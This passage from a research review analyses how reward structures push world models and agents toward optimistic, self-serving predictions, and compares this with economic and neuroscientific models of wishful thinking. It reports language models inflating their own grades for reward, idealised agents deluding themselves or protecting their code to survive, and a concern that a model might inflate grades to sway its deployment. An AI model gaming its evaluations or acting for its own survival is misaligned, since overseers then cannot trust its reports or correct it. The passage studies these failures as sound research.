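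A model can also satisfy the reward without learning much about individual answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied RLCR on Qwen3-8B and found that the model's stated confidence stayed concentrated on a few values. The model shifted between these values until its average confidence was about right, but it didn't learn to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model sometimes produces, and this model rarely stated low confidence early in training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes having the model compute its confidence directly as a number instead of writing it out, so that ordinary gradient descent can correct it.

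### Scoring a forecast against the whole task

An agent may take dozens of steps before it succeeds or fails. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains why accurate confidence in each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the agent succeeds about 60% of the time. But if it can notice a failed step and retry, it may succeed much more often.

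Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore scored the agent's confidence at every step against the final result. The agent, another version of Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. During training it attempted each task six times, and the results also served as labels for its forecasts. Four versions of the calibration reward lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The error stayed at 0.43 for a control agent that was rewarded for success and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for accurate forecasts.

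This supports the view that agents need to be scored on their forecasts, but much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Before training, its average stated confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. (About 20% of attempts succeeded, so failed attempts must have had more steps on average.) After training, its average confidence was between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error, but its forecasts would have been useless for deciding when to intervene.

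The trained agent did a little better. Of the most confident tenth of its forecasts in the first three steps, 56% to 66% came from attempts that succeeded, compared with 49% before training. Hathidara traced the gain to the agent recognizing earlier which tasks it would fail. In ALFWorld, the trained agent was no better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, though it improved somewhat in the early steps of another game, TextWorld. Such forecasts could help decide which tasks to hand to a person, but they wouldn't reliably show that an attempt was going wrong. Each version was trained only once, so the differences between the four rewards are uncertain.

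### When one policy both predicts and acts

In WMLLM, the forecast is also part of how the agent searches for a solution. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, use one language model to propose a candidate, such as a molecule, and to predict its properties before an outside program evaluates it. The model thus serves as both policy and world model. If $s_t$ is the candidate's score and $D_t$ measures the difference between predicted and actual properties, the reward for step $t$ is

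$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,s_t + \alpha\,(1 - D_t).$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the prediction matters. The reward for a series of attempts is the highest $r_t$ in the series.

Prediction helped in the main test, where the agent had to find molecules that did well on five properties within 3,000 evaluations. An agent that could revise its candidates but made no predictions had an average best score of 4.07. Requiring it to predict first raised this to 4.33 without further training. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward raised it to 4.39, but this further increase was well within the variation between the five runs. Most of the gain therefore came from making predictions rather than from being rewarded for their accuracy.

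The prediction error is, in one respect, a real check on optimism. The outside program determines the actual properties, and a high prediction adds no reward by itself. If the outcome falls short of the prediction, $D_t$ grows and the reward for that step falls. This is a firmer check than MnM's penalty, which depends on a classifier that the agent has to learn. Prediction errors also shrank as the agent gained experience.

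But the policy also chooses what it has to predict. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a familiar candidate that scores 0.70 and is predicted perfectly gives a reward of 0.85. A new candidate that scores 0.80 with a prediction error of 0.20 gives only 0.80. The agent can therefore increase its reward by proposing worse candidates whose properties it can already predict.

Taking the highest reward in the series creates a stronger incentive for optimism, because bad forecasts on the other steps don't reduce the agent's reward. Suppose every candidate scores 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, $D_t$ is the squared error of the predicted score, and $\alpha$ is again 0.5. The table gives the expected reward for two ways of predicting.

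| Prediction | One attempt | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5, the true average | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Always 0.8, the good outcome | 0.66 | 0.89 |

With one attempt, the honest forecast earns a higher reward. With five, at least one candidate will almost certainly score 0.8, and the reward counts only that success, which the optimistic forecast predicted exactly. The evaluator is independent of the agent, but the rule for combining its results still favours a self-serving model. Li and colleagues report smaller absolute errors after an initial round of supervised training, but this doesn't show whether the remaining errors are mostly overestimates.

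Scoring the forecast at every attempt, as Hathidara's method does at every step, would remove this particular incentive. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) also compares an agent's belief before acting with the verified outcome and uses the difference as a training signal. It reports better calibration and task performance on single questions and on a multi-turn personal-assistant task.

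## Wishful thinking in people: economic models and experiments

People also overestimate their chances, and economists have asked what they might gain from it. Looking forward to a holiday is pleasant in itself, and more so if we expect good weather. Several economic models treat this pleasure as a reason to hold false beliefs. In one of them, the distorted belief has the same formula as the distorted world model in VMBPO, the algorithm that learns its dynamics by assuming success.

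### Why a little optimism pays

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, model a person whose happiness depends partly on what they expect to happen. Economists call this part anticipatory utility. Optimism raises anticipatory utility but leads to worse decisions, because the person acts on the optimistic belief. The optimal belief maximises the person's average happiness over time, calculated with the true probabilities.

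Their main example is an investor who splits their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one, looks forward to the result, and then spends whatever they have. Let $q$ be the investor's belief, $p$ the truth, and $\pi_q$ the investment that looks best under $q$. Well-being is then

$$W(q) = \tfrac12 J_q(\pi_q) + \tfrac12 J_p(\pi_q),$$

where $J_q$ is the utility that the investor expects and $J_p$ is the utility that the investment really gives on average.

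Suppose the investor starts from the truth and moves a small probability $\epsilon$ from a bad outcome to a good one. Anticipated utility rises by about $\epsilon\,(u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}})$. The investment also changes, by some amount $k\epsilon$. But the investor was at the best possible investment, where the curve of real utility is flat, so a small move away from it costs only about $\tfrac12 c\,(k\epsilon)^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. Together,

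$$W(q) - W(p) \approx \tfrac12\left[\epsilon\,(u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}}) - \tfrac12 c\,k^2\epsilon^2\right].$$

The benefit is proportional to the distortion and the harm is proportional to its square, so a small enough distortion always does more good than harm, provided that the investor has something at stake.

For example, suppose the safe asset returns the amount invested. The risky asset doubles the money with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses all of it. The investor starts with wealth of 1, and utility is the logarithm of final wealth.

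| Believed chance of success | Share invested | Anticipated utility | Real average utility | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (the truth) | 20% | 0.0201 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| 0.61 | 22% | 0.0244 | 0.0199 | 0.0222 |
| 0.62 | 24% | 0.0291 | 0.0193 | 0.0242 |
| 0.824 (the optimal belief) | 65% | 0.228 | −0.118 | 0.055 |

The first step away from the truth adds 0.0043 to anticipation and lowers real utility by 0.0002. Doubling the distortion roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the loss. The gain exceeds the loss for small distortions, but the best distortion need not be small. The investor with the optimal belief anticipates a result as good as a sure gain of 26%, but on average gets one as bad as a sure loss of 11%.

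The optimal belief can even be certainty. Suppose someone chooses between option A, which returns 1 or 3 with equal probability, and option B, which always returns 2.3, and that utility equals the return. Someone who knows the odds picks B and has a well-being of 2.3. Someone who is sure that A will return 3 picks A, expects 3 and gets 2 on average, and so has a well-being of 2.5.

Brunnermeier and Parker prove that the investor in their model either takes a larger position than a rational investor would or bets in the opposite direction. The investor may also buy an asset that loses money on average if, like a lottery ticket, it has a small chance of a very large payoff. In a market made up of such investors, some bet against others. One example has an asset that loses 60% a quarter of the time and gains 20% otherwise, so at a price of 1 it breaks even on average. The price settles at 0.986,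 where 78% of investors put the chance of a gain at 0.82 and buy, and the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet on a fall. The true chance is 0.75, so both groups are wishful thinkers who overestimate the chance that their own bet will pay off.

Brunnermeier and Parker note that in this theory, any change false beliefs cause in a person's actions lowers well-being. This optimism therefore differs from the exploratory kind. If well-being depended only on the final outcome, accurate beliefs would be optimal, and $W$ would reduce to $J_p(\pi_q)$, the real return of the policy a model produces, which is the objective of optimal model design.

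### A cost for departing from the evidence

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, also assume that people enjoy optimistic beliefs, but they replace the cost of bad decisions with a cost for the distortion itself. Their reasoning is that a belief becomes harder to sustain as the evidence against it grows. For a given action, the person chooses the belief that solves

$$\max_q \left\{ \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) - \frac{1}{\theta}\, D(q \,\|\, p) \right\}.$$

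The number $\theta$ measures how easily the person can distort their beliefs. At the maximum, shifting a little probability between outcomes gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ must equal the same constant:

$$u(x) - \frac{1}{\theta}\left(\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}.$$

Solving for $q$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\theta u(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,e^{\theta u(x')}}.$$

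At $\theta = 1$, a person with option A multiplies the odds of the better outcome by $e^2$, about 7.4, and so gives it a probability of 0.88. The shift is largest when the better outcome is somewhat unlikely. With the same stakes, a true probability of 27% becomes a belief of 73%, while 1% becomes only 7% and 0% stays at 0%.

Caplin and Leahy use the formula to explain procrastination. Suppose doing a task today lowers a person's utility by 1. Doing it tomorrow lowers utility by 0.5 if they are free and by 2 if they are busy, with equal probability. The average loss from waiting is 1.25, so they should do the task today. At $\theta = 1$ the wishful thinker believes there is an 82% chance of being free, expects a loss of 0.77 from waiting, and waits. The model also includes a penalty of 0.22 for distorting beliefs, which brings the total loss from waiting to 0.99, barely below the loss of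 1 from doing the task today.

After the person picks the best belief, the value of an action is

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{\theta u}\right].$$

Caplin and Leahy point out that someone with accurate beliefs and a taste for risk would make the same choices as a wishful thinker. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what people believe as well as what they choose.

In a second version of the model, people distort how they interpret each new piece of evidence instead of distorting their overall belief. Two people who want different things to be true can then see the same ambiguous evidence and both become more confident. Their beliefs can also drift further from the truth as evidence accumulates. The first version rules out this drift because it ties the belief to all the evidence so far.

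### The decision-maker who expects the worst

Hansen and Sargent, in their 2008 book *Robustness*, model people who worry that their understanding of the economy is wrong. Such a person wants a decision that will hold up under any plausible alternative. For each action, they consider the belief that makes it look worst, with a KL cost that keeps this belief close to the evidence, and then choose the action with the best worst case. Caplin and Leahy show that this amounts to replacing $\theta$ with $-\theta$ in their own formula:

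$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-\theta u(x)}.$$

With the same task and $\theta = 1$, the robust decision-maker acts as if there were an 82% chance of being busy tomorrow. Waiting then has an expected cost of 1.73, so they do the task today.

The table applies these theories to the gamble. The value of A is the average of the anticipated and real returns in the second row, and it includes the penalty for distortion in the last two rows.

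| Theory | Believed chance of a 3 | Expected return of A | Value of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | B |
| Brunnermeier and Parker | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 | A |
| Caplin and Leahy, $\theta = 1$ | 0.88 | 2.76 | 2.43 | A |
| Hansen and Sargent, $\theta = 1$ | 0.12 | 1.24 | 1.57 | B |

Caplin and Leahy don't claim that everyone is a wishful thinker. They accept that caution may better explain asset prices, including the high average return on shares, and suggest that optimism better describes entrepreneurs. They cite a study from 2000 in which the median entrepreneur earned 35% less than their predicted earnings in another job.

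### Farmers and bakers

People often believe what suits them, but it is hard to show that this is why they believe it. In a 1968 study, people at a racetrack who had already bet were more confident in their horse than people still waiting to bet. Those who had bet stood to win money, but the horse's performance also reflected on their judgement. In experiments on legal bargaining, people playing the plaintiff predicted higher awards than people playing the defendant, but each group may simply have remembered more of the arguments for its own side.

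Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, designed an experiment to exclude both explanations. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past prices, labelled as wheat prices but adapted from real stock prices, and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price exceeded £4,000. "Bakers", who had to buy wheat, earned £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell short of £16,000. He assigned the roles at random, both groups saw the same charts, and everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. Cautious students had a reason to predict a price that was bad for them, because the bonus would make up for it if they were right.

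Farmers still predicted higher prices than bakers ($p < 0.0002$), and the difference was larger for charts that students felt less certain about. Mayraz also varied the maximum bonus from £1 to £5. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, a false belief costs more money when the bonus is larger, so five times the bonus should cut the bias to a fifth. The bias didn't shrink, and Mayraz could reject that prediction ($p < 0.014$).

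His own explanation is that people don't choose their beliefs at all. Wanting something to be true simply distorts their judgement, according to

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\psi f(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the person's payoff if $x$ happens and $\psi$ measures how optimistic they are. If the undistorted belief about the price is a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each extra pound on the price adds $\kappa$ to a farmer's payoff, this formula moves the farmer's average prediction up by $\psi\kappa\sigma^2$. The accuracy bonus doesn't appear in that expression.

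Later experiments cast doubt on this result. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate it in 2022 and found apparent pessimism instead. Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks in 2019, and in 2021 Barron found no sign that people update their beliefs more readily towards winning a prize than away from it. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that desires affected people's predictions but not their stated probabilities or confidence.

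### Good news, bad news and a statistical trap

Other experiments test how people revise their beliefs. Participants estimate their own risk of a bad event, such as an illness, learn how common it is, and then estimate their risk again. Sharot, Korn and Dolan reported in 2011 that people gave less weight to bad news than to good news. If so, optimism could persist even when people receive plenty of accurate information.

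Shah and colleagues replied in 2016 that people with no bias could produce the same pattern, and Burton and colleagues raised similar doubts in 2022. Suppose a woman believes that the average risk of an illness is 30% and has good reason to think her own risk is half the average, so she estimates 15%. She then learns that the average is 20%, and correctly lowers her estimate to 10%. If the researchers call news bad whenever the average exceeds a person's first estimate of their own risk, they will count this as bad news, since 20% is more than 15%. She will seem to have responded to bad news by becoming more optimistic.

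The opposite mistake can happen with people whose risk is above average. But if a few people face very high risks, most people are below the average, so the two mistakes don't cancel. Engelmann and colleagues add that these studies didn't experimentally vary what people wanted to be true. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for wishful thinking, though the criticism doesn't show that people update without bias.

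### Judging patterns under threat of a shock

Engelmann and colleagues varied what people wanted in five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, 60 people judged whether a striped patch that appeared for 0.15 seconds tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which direction was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer had no effect on the shock, and they could win up to €20 for reporting accurately what they saw.

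Someone who wants to feel safe has a reason to see the harmless pattern, so the researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. They swapped the dangerous direction between trials so that a habit of answering "left" couldn't produce a difference. The next three experiments were online and used a loss of money instead of a shock. One repeated the task with striped patches, one asked people to combine eight patches, and one asked whether a picture had more red or blue dots.

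In all four experiments, people were significantly less accurate when the pattern threatened them. The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to read, and it persisted in later trials. It was also consistently stronger in some people than in others.

Paying more for accuracy had no effect on wishful thinking in the first three experiments, even when the prize rose from £0.05 to £10. It did reduce wishful thinking in the dot experiment, where people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. The reduction came from participants who worked harder and became more accurate. The higher prize apparently helped by getting people to collect better evidence, not by making them more honest with themselves about the evidence they had.

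Larger losses made people report more anxiety but did not significantly increase wishful thinking. In all the optimistic formulas above, the distortion grows with the stakes, so this result is a problem for them. In the fifth experiment, 600 people saw the same kind of monetary outcome described either as a loss or as a gain. People showed wishful thinking about losses but were pessimistic about gains. This may explain the mixed results of earlier experiments, which nearly all offered gains.

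It is less clear how much wishful thinking affects professional forecasters. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) finds that financial analysts react too little to news when they forecast a firm's earnings per share, and too much when they forecast the same firm's capital spending. The paper's model explains both patterns with one number, the cost of distorting beliefs about how precise news is. Analysts in the model underreact when this cost is high and overreact when it is low. The fit is suggestive, but unlike an experiment, it doesn't separate the effect of what the analysts wanted from the effects of other differences between the two forecasts.

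### What the shared formula shows

In the one-step gamble, VMBPO's formula for its best model is exactly Caplin and Leahy's, with $\eta$ in place of $\theta$. The match extends to longer problems. In the version of their model with many periods, the value of a state is the utility now plus a term for the future:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ u(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[e^{\theta V(s')}\right] \right\},$$

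where $\beta$ discounts later periods. If we set $\beta = 1$ and multiply by $\theta$, the expression in braces becomes the value that Chow and colleagues give to an action, $\eta\, r + \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{V}]$. The match covers beliefs about what will happen, but not the choice of action. Caplin and Leahy's person simply takes the best one, while VMBPO also charges the policy for moving away from its previous version.

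Some conclusions therefore apply, without new evidence, to any agent that follows either theory. Such an agent will overvalue gambles, distort its beliefs more when more is at stake, and never expect an impossible outcome.

Beliefs distorted for different reasons can follow the same formula, because maximising any expected value minus a KL penalty gives the same exponential. For Caplin and Leahy, the expected value is pleasure that a person feels now. In VMBPO, it is part of a lower bound on the log-probability of success, and a higher score affects only how training changes the network's weights. Mayraz gets the same formula for people who don't maximise anything when they form beliefs. The shared formula is therefore not evidence that VMBPO's model enjoys its predictions, or that people estimate probabilities by assuming success.

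The two cases also respond to different corrections. Giving the KL penalty more weight relative to the reward always makes VMBPO's model more accurate in the gamble. Paying people more for accuracy had no effect in most of the experiments, so the payment can't be equivalent to the KL penalty. Better evidence did help people, but it wouldn't help VMBPO. Caplin and Leahy suggest that people have little room for wishful thinking about a coin they know to be fair, and more if they are unsure whether it is fair. In their terms, $\theta$ is very small for the known coin. VMBPO's $\eta$ is fixed regardless of what the agent knows.

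The experiment with gains and losses is the hardest to explain with the formula. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the formula's probabilities, because rescaling them cancels the extra factor. If people feel losses more sharply than gains, the formula allows more optimism about losses, but still some about gains. The participants instead switched to pessimism, which would require $\theta$ to change sign.

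## Agents whose goals are written as predictions, and the case for keeping the two apart

The wishful thinker in Caplin and Leahy's model enjoys an optimistic belief but makes worse decisions because of it. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, optimistic predictions have a practical use. The agent predicts that it will get what it wants, then acts to make the prediction come true. The prediction ends up accurate if the agent succeeds, but it is wrong if the agent can't act.

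### How a false prediction can start an action

Active inference is part of the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. The principle starts from the fact that living things stay within a narrow range of conditions. A healthy fish is nearly always in water, so being out of water is improbable for a fish. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains how a brain could keep such events rare. In this account, the brain holds a model that gives each observation $y$ a probability, and it tries to keep $-\log p(y)$ low. Because it can't compute this quantity directly, it minimises an upper limit on it, called free energy. It can do this by changing its estimate of the world to fit the observation, or by acting to change the observation.

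Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent that senses the temperature and can move to warmer or cooler places. It started at 20 degrees and "desired" 4. Its world model expressed this desire as a force that pulled its temperature towards 4, though no such force existed. With equal confidence in its sensor and its model, the agent estimated a temperature between 4 and 20 while it couldn't move. Once it could move, it went to a place where the temperature was 4, and its estimate became correct.

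A simpler version, which ignores rates of change, shows what decides the size of the error. Up to a constant, the free energy is

$$F = \frac{(y-m)^2}{2v_s} + \frac{(m-4)^2}{2v_g},$$

where $y$ is the thermometer reading, $m$ is the agent's estimate, and $v_s$ and $v_g$ are the variances it assigns to the sensor and the goal. A small variance means high confidence. The last column of the table gives the amount by which $F$ starts to fall for each degree of cooling.

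| Sensor variance | Goal variance | Estimate when stuck at 20 degrees | Pull to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 19.8 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 19.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.2 | 15.8 |

The second row shows that the agent doesn't need a badly wrong belief to act. With a precise sensor, even a small mismatch pushes it strongly to act. Weakening the goal also makes the estimate accurate, but then the agent has little reason to move. The agent in the last row gives its goal far more weight than its sensor. If it can move, it cools down quickly, but if it is stuck, it stays at 20 degrees but estimates 4.2.

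Another drawback of storing the goal in the dynamics is that learning more accurate dynamics would erase the goal. If Buckley and colleagues' agent learned from experience that nothing pulls its temperature towards 4, it would no longer have a reason to move.

The simulation shows that such an agent can work, but not that brains work this way. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) says that the principle is a mathematical statement and so cannot be falsified, though claims about the particular systems it describes may be falsifiable.

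### Where the preference sits

Other versions of active inference leave the dynamics unchanged. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with control as inference, which infers actions by assuming success. Control as inference adds a separate variable for success and, in its usual form, holds the dynamics at their true values. Active inference puts the preference into the model without an extra variable, as a biased distribution over observations, $\tilde p(o)$, which gives rewarding observations a high probability.

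Whether this bias damages the agent's forecasts depends on where the agent uses it. In Millidge and colleagues' version, the agent prefers plans $\pi$ with a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log \tilde p(o)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The first term measures how well the expected observations match the preference. The second is the information the agent expects to gain about the state $s$. The forecast $q(o \mid \pi)$ is separate from $\tilde p(o)$, so it can be accurate even though $\tilde p(o)$ is not. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the separation explicit by writing the preference as an extra factor beside the ordinary terms for transitions and observations. An agent built this way could learn better dynamics without losing its goal.

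But an agent that forecasts accurately can still make the worse choice. Take option A, which returns 1 or 3 with equal probability, and option B, which always returns 2.3, and let $\log \tilde p(o)$ equal the return plus a constant. The agent correctly predicts an average of 2 from A. It also learns which outcome occurred when it sees the result, and the formula counts this as an information gain of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A therefore scores 2.69 and beats B. The agent gets the average return it predicted, so its prediction gap is zero, but it earns 0.3 less than it would from B. More experience doesn't help, because each new gamble is as uncertain as the last. Larger rewards do help, since tripling them raises B to 6.9 and A only to 6.69. In VMBPO, larger rewards favour the gamble instead.

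*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) traces this kind of behaviour to using a desired distribution. When observations are precise, an agent using one common version of active inference tries to match that whole distribution instead of seeking the best outcome. The paper questions whether preferences should be expressed this way, since control as inference doesn't require it. The boundary between the two theories isn't sharp, though, since *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control.

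### Why beliefs shouldn't be trained to report success

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a more general argument for keeping beliefs apart from goals. They imagine an agent in which one part forms beliefs, aiming only at accuracy, and another chooses actions, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. The second part therefore sees only an estimate of its success, which it can raise either by doing better or by misleading the first part. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, misleading it may be easier.

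Demski and Garrabrant call this a "straw agent design", because real systems rarely contain two separate agents with goals of their own. But even without two agents, the same incentive appears whenever a system optimises an estimate of success without direct feedback on the success itself. If a model is trained to raise the return it predicts, each training step moves it towards more favourable predictions, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

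They also warn against safeguards that work only while one part stays as strong as another. MnM's penalty, for example, works only while the classifier can recognise the model's false predictions.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own work on three tasks. When the grades set the reward, the models inflated them substantially without becoming more accurate, particularly on summarisation, where quality is harder to define. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the models inflated them less but could still be somewhat overconfident.

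Another argument for separation is that predictions and actions get different feedback. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay that calls its argument conjectural, points out that a prediction comes with a clear correction. If the model gave a 3 a probability of 0.5 and a 3 occurs, it can raise that probability. An action shows only its own result, not what another action would have earned. The essay argues that a learner therefore has to train a predictor first and use its predictions to judge actions. (It concedes that policy-gradient methods partly avoid this, though their updates are much noisier.) If the score for actions also trains the predictor, the agent's own success can distort the predictions it uses to judge its actions.

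### Goals still have to decide what to model

An agent with limited memory can't completely separate its model from its goals. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world and can't store a full model of it. Only the agent's goals can determine which details matter enough to keep. Value-equivalent models already rely on this idea. In the gamble, the goal can determine that the model needs only A's average return, but the value of that average, 2, still comes from the data.

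An agent's goals can determine what it investigates without determining what it concludes, but they can still influence its conclusions through the evidence it collects. Suppose a program passes a test half the time, and an agent that wants it to pass reruns the test after each failure, up to three runs in total. The agent ends with a pass 87.5% of the time. If the part of the agent that forms beliefs receives only the last result, it will greatly overestimate the program's reliability, even though every result it received was real. If it receives the results of every run, it can estimate the true rate of 50%. Giving the belief-forming part a record of what the agent did is therefore a useful safeguard.

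Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* suggests that something similar happens in people. Checking a source is an action, and if reward influences it even slightly, a person can learn not to check.

Demski and Garrabrant want an agent's parts to form a unified system rather than stay in permanent conflict. But they leave open how to give a part a job without also giving it a reason to make the rest of the system believe it has done that job.

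### The delusion box

Even a perfect method of forming beliefs can't protect an agent from deluding itself if it controls its own observations. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this problem with a "delusion box", a program between the environment and the agent's senses that the agent can rewrite freely. They compare four idealised agents that have unlimited computing power, learn about their environment and plan ahead.

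| Agent | What it maximises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward it observes | uses the box to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | observations that meet its goal, preferably soon | uses the box to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | the number of correct predictions | uses the box to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | what it learns about the environment | does not use the box consistently |

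The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Suppose its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it believes with probability $P$ that it has a box. Using the box earns at least $P$ on average, and not using it earns at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, it needs a probability of two thirds. This agent changes only its reward signal and still receives accurate information about the world, which the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose when they replace their observations.

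The prediction-seeking agent is the most important case for separating beliefs from goals, because its only goal is accuracy. A reward for accuracy leads to honest beliefs only if it doesn't also influence which data the agent chooses. If it does, the agent can make the world easier to predict instead of predicting it better. The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive, because it gains most from observations it couldn't predict. It can learn very little from a program it wrote itself.

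Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. This gives the reinforcement-learning agent a reason to protect its code, since a damaged agent can't operate the box. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that only tries to survive. The prediction-seeking agent needs information to avoid threats, but new information leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but only so that it can keep learning.

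They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems premature, because an agent whose only goal is to learn has no reason to do any other job. They also present their results as informal arguments rather than theorems, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment.

The temperature agent has the same weakness as the goal-seeking one. Its free energy depends on the thermometer reading, so cooling the thermometer works as well as cooling the surroundings. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent whose goal is a cold room would then gain nothing by putting ice on the thermometer, provided its model is accurate enough to predict the effect. But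 if training also rewards the model for predicting success, the agent no longer needs to tamper with its observations, because its model can falsely predict success. Training the model independently therefore matters more under this proposal.

The result for the reinforcement-learning agent also assumes that the agent plans to maximise the observed reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent that is trained by reward and can plan will generally be trying to do something else.

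### What separate training blocks in Dreamer

Many practical agents already train the model and the policy separately. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes how DreamerV3 does this. The world model learns from stored experience by reconstructing each image and predicting the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The policy and the value estimates learn only from sequences that the world model generates. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that these sequences consist of compressed states rather than images.

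Separate gradient updates keep the policy and the world model apart. The update that improves the policy's imagined return changes the policy and leaves the world model fixed. In the gamble, the model's probability of a 3 would then depend only on the recorded outcomes, and with enough data it would settle at 1/2. This removes the incentive that makes a model self-serving, though *Optimistic World Models* deliberately restores a weak version of it.

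An agent can perform well when its world model and policy are trained separately. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3, which is trained this way, did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

#### The policy can still find the errors

Blocking the gradient stops the policy's objective from changing the model, but the policy can still change to exploit the model. The Doom agent and the maze planner both exploited models that stayed fixed throughout the search. Separate gradients therefore don't replace ensembles, uncertainty penalties or limits on search.

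#### The policy still chooses the data

As with the two slot-machine arms, a Dreamer-style model can stay wrong about actions that the policy avoids. Rare experiences also have little effect on its training. If a robot has stored a million steps and only 100 of them are on a wet floor, an excess loss of 5 on each of those steps raises the average loss by only 0.0005. The model can therefore have a low average loss and still fail when a new plan crosses the wet floor.

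An accurate model can make a delusion box easier to use. If covering a camera produces a high recorded reward, a model trained on the recordings will correctly predict that reward, and the policy will learn to cover the camera. Demski and Garrabrant describe a partial remedy by Everitt and colleagues, called decoupled reinforcement learning, in which feedback about one state comes from other states, so a corrupted state can't supply the feedback about its own value.

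#### Optimism can return through selection

Developers can bring back the incentive for optimistic predictions through model selection, even without a gradient. If they train several equally accurate world models and keep the one that predicts the highest return, the optimizer's curse applies, and the chosen model will tend to overestimate return. They can avoid favoring high forecasts by choosing the model based on its accuracy on fresh data or the actual return of its policy.

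Africa and Ting also worry that a language model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its reward.
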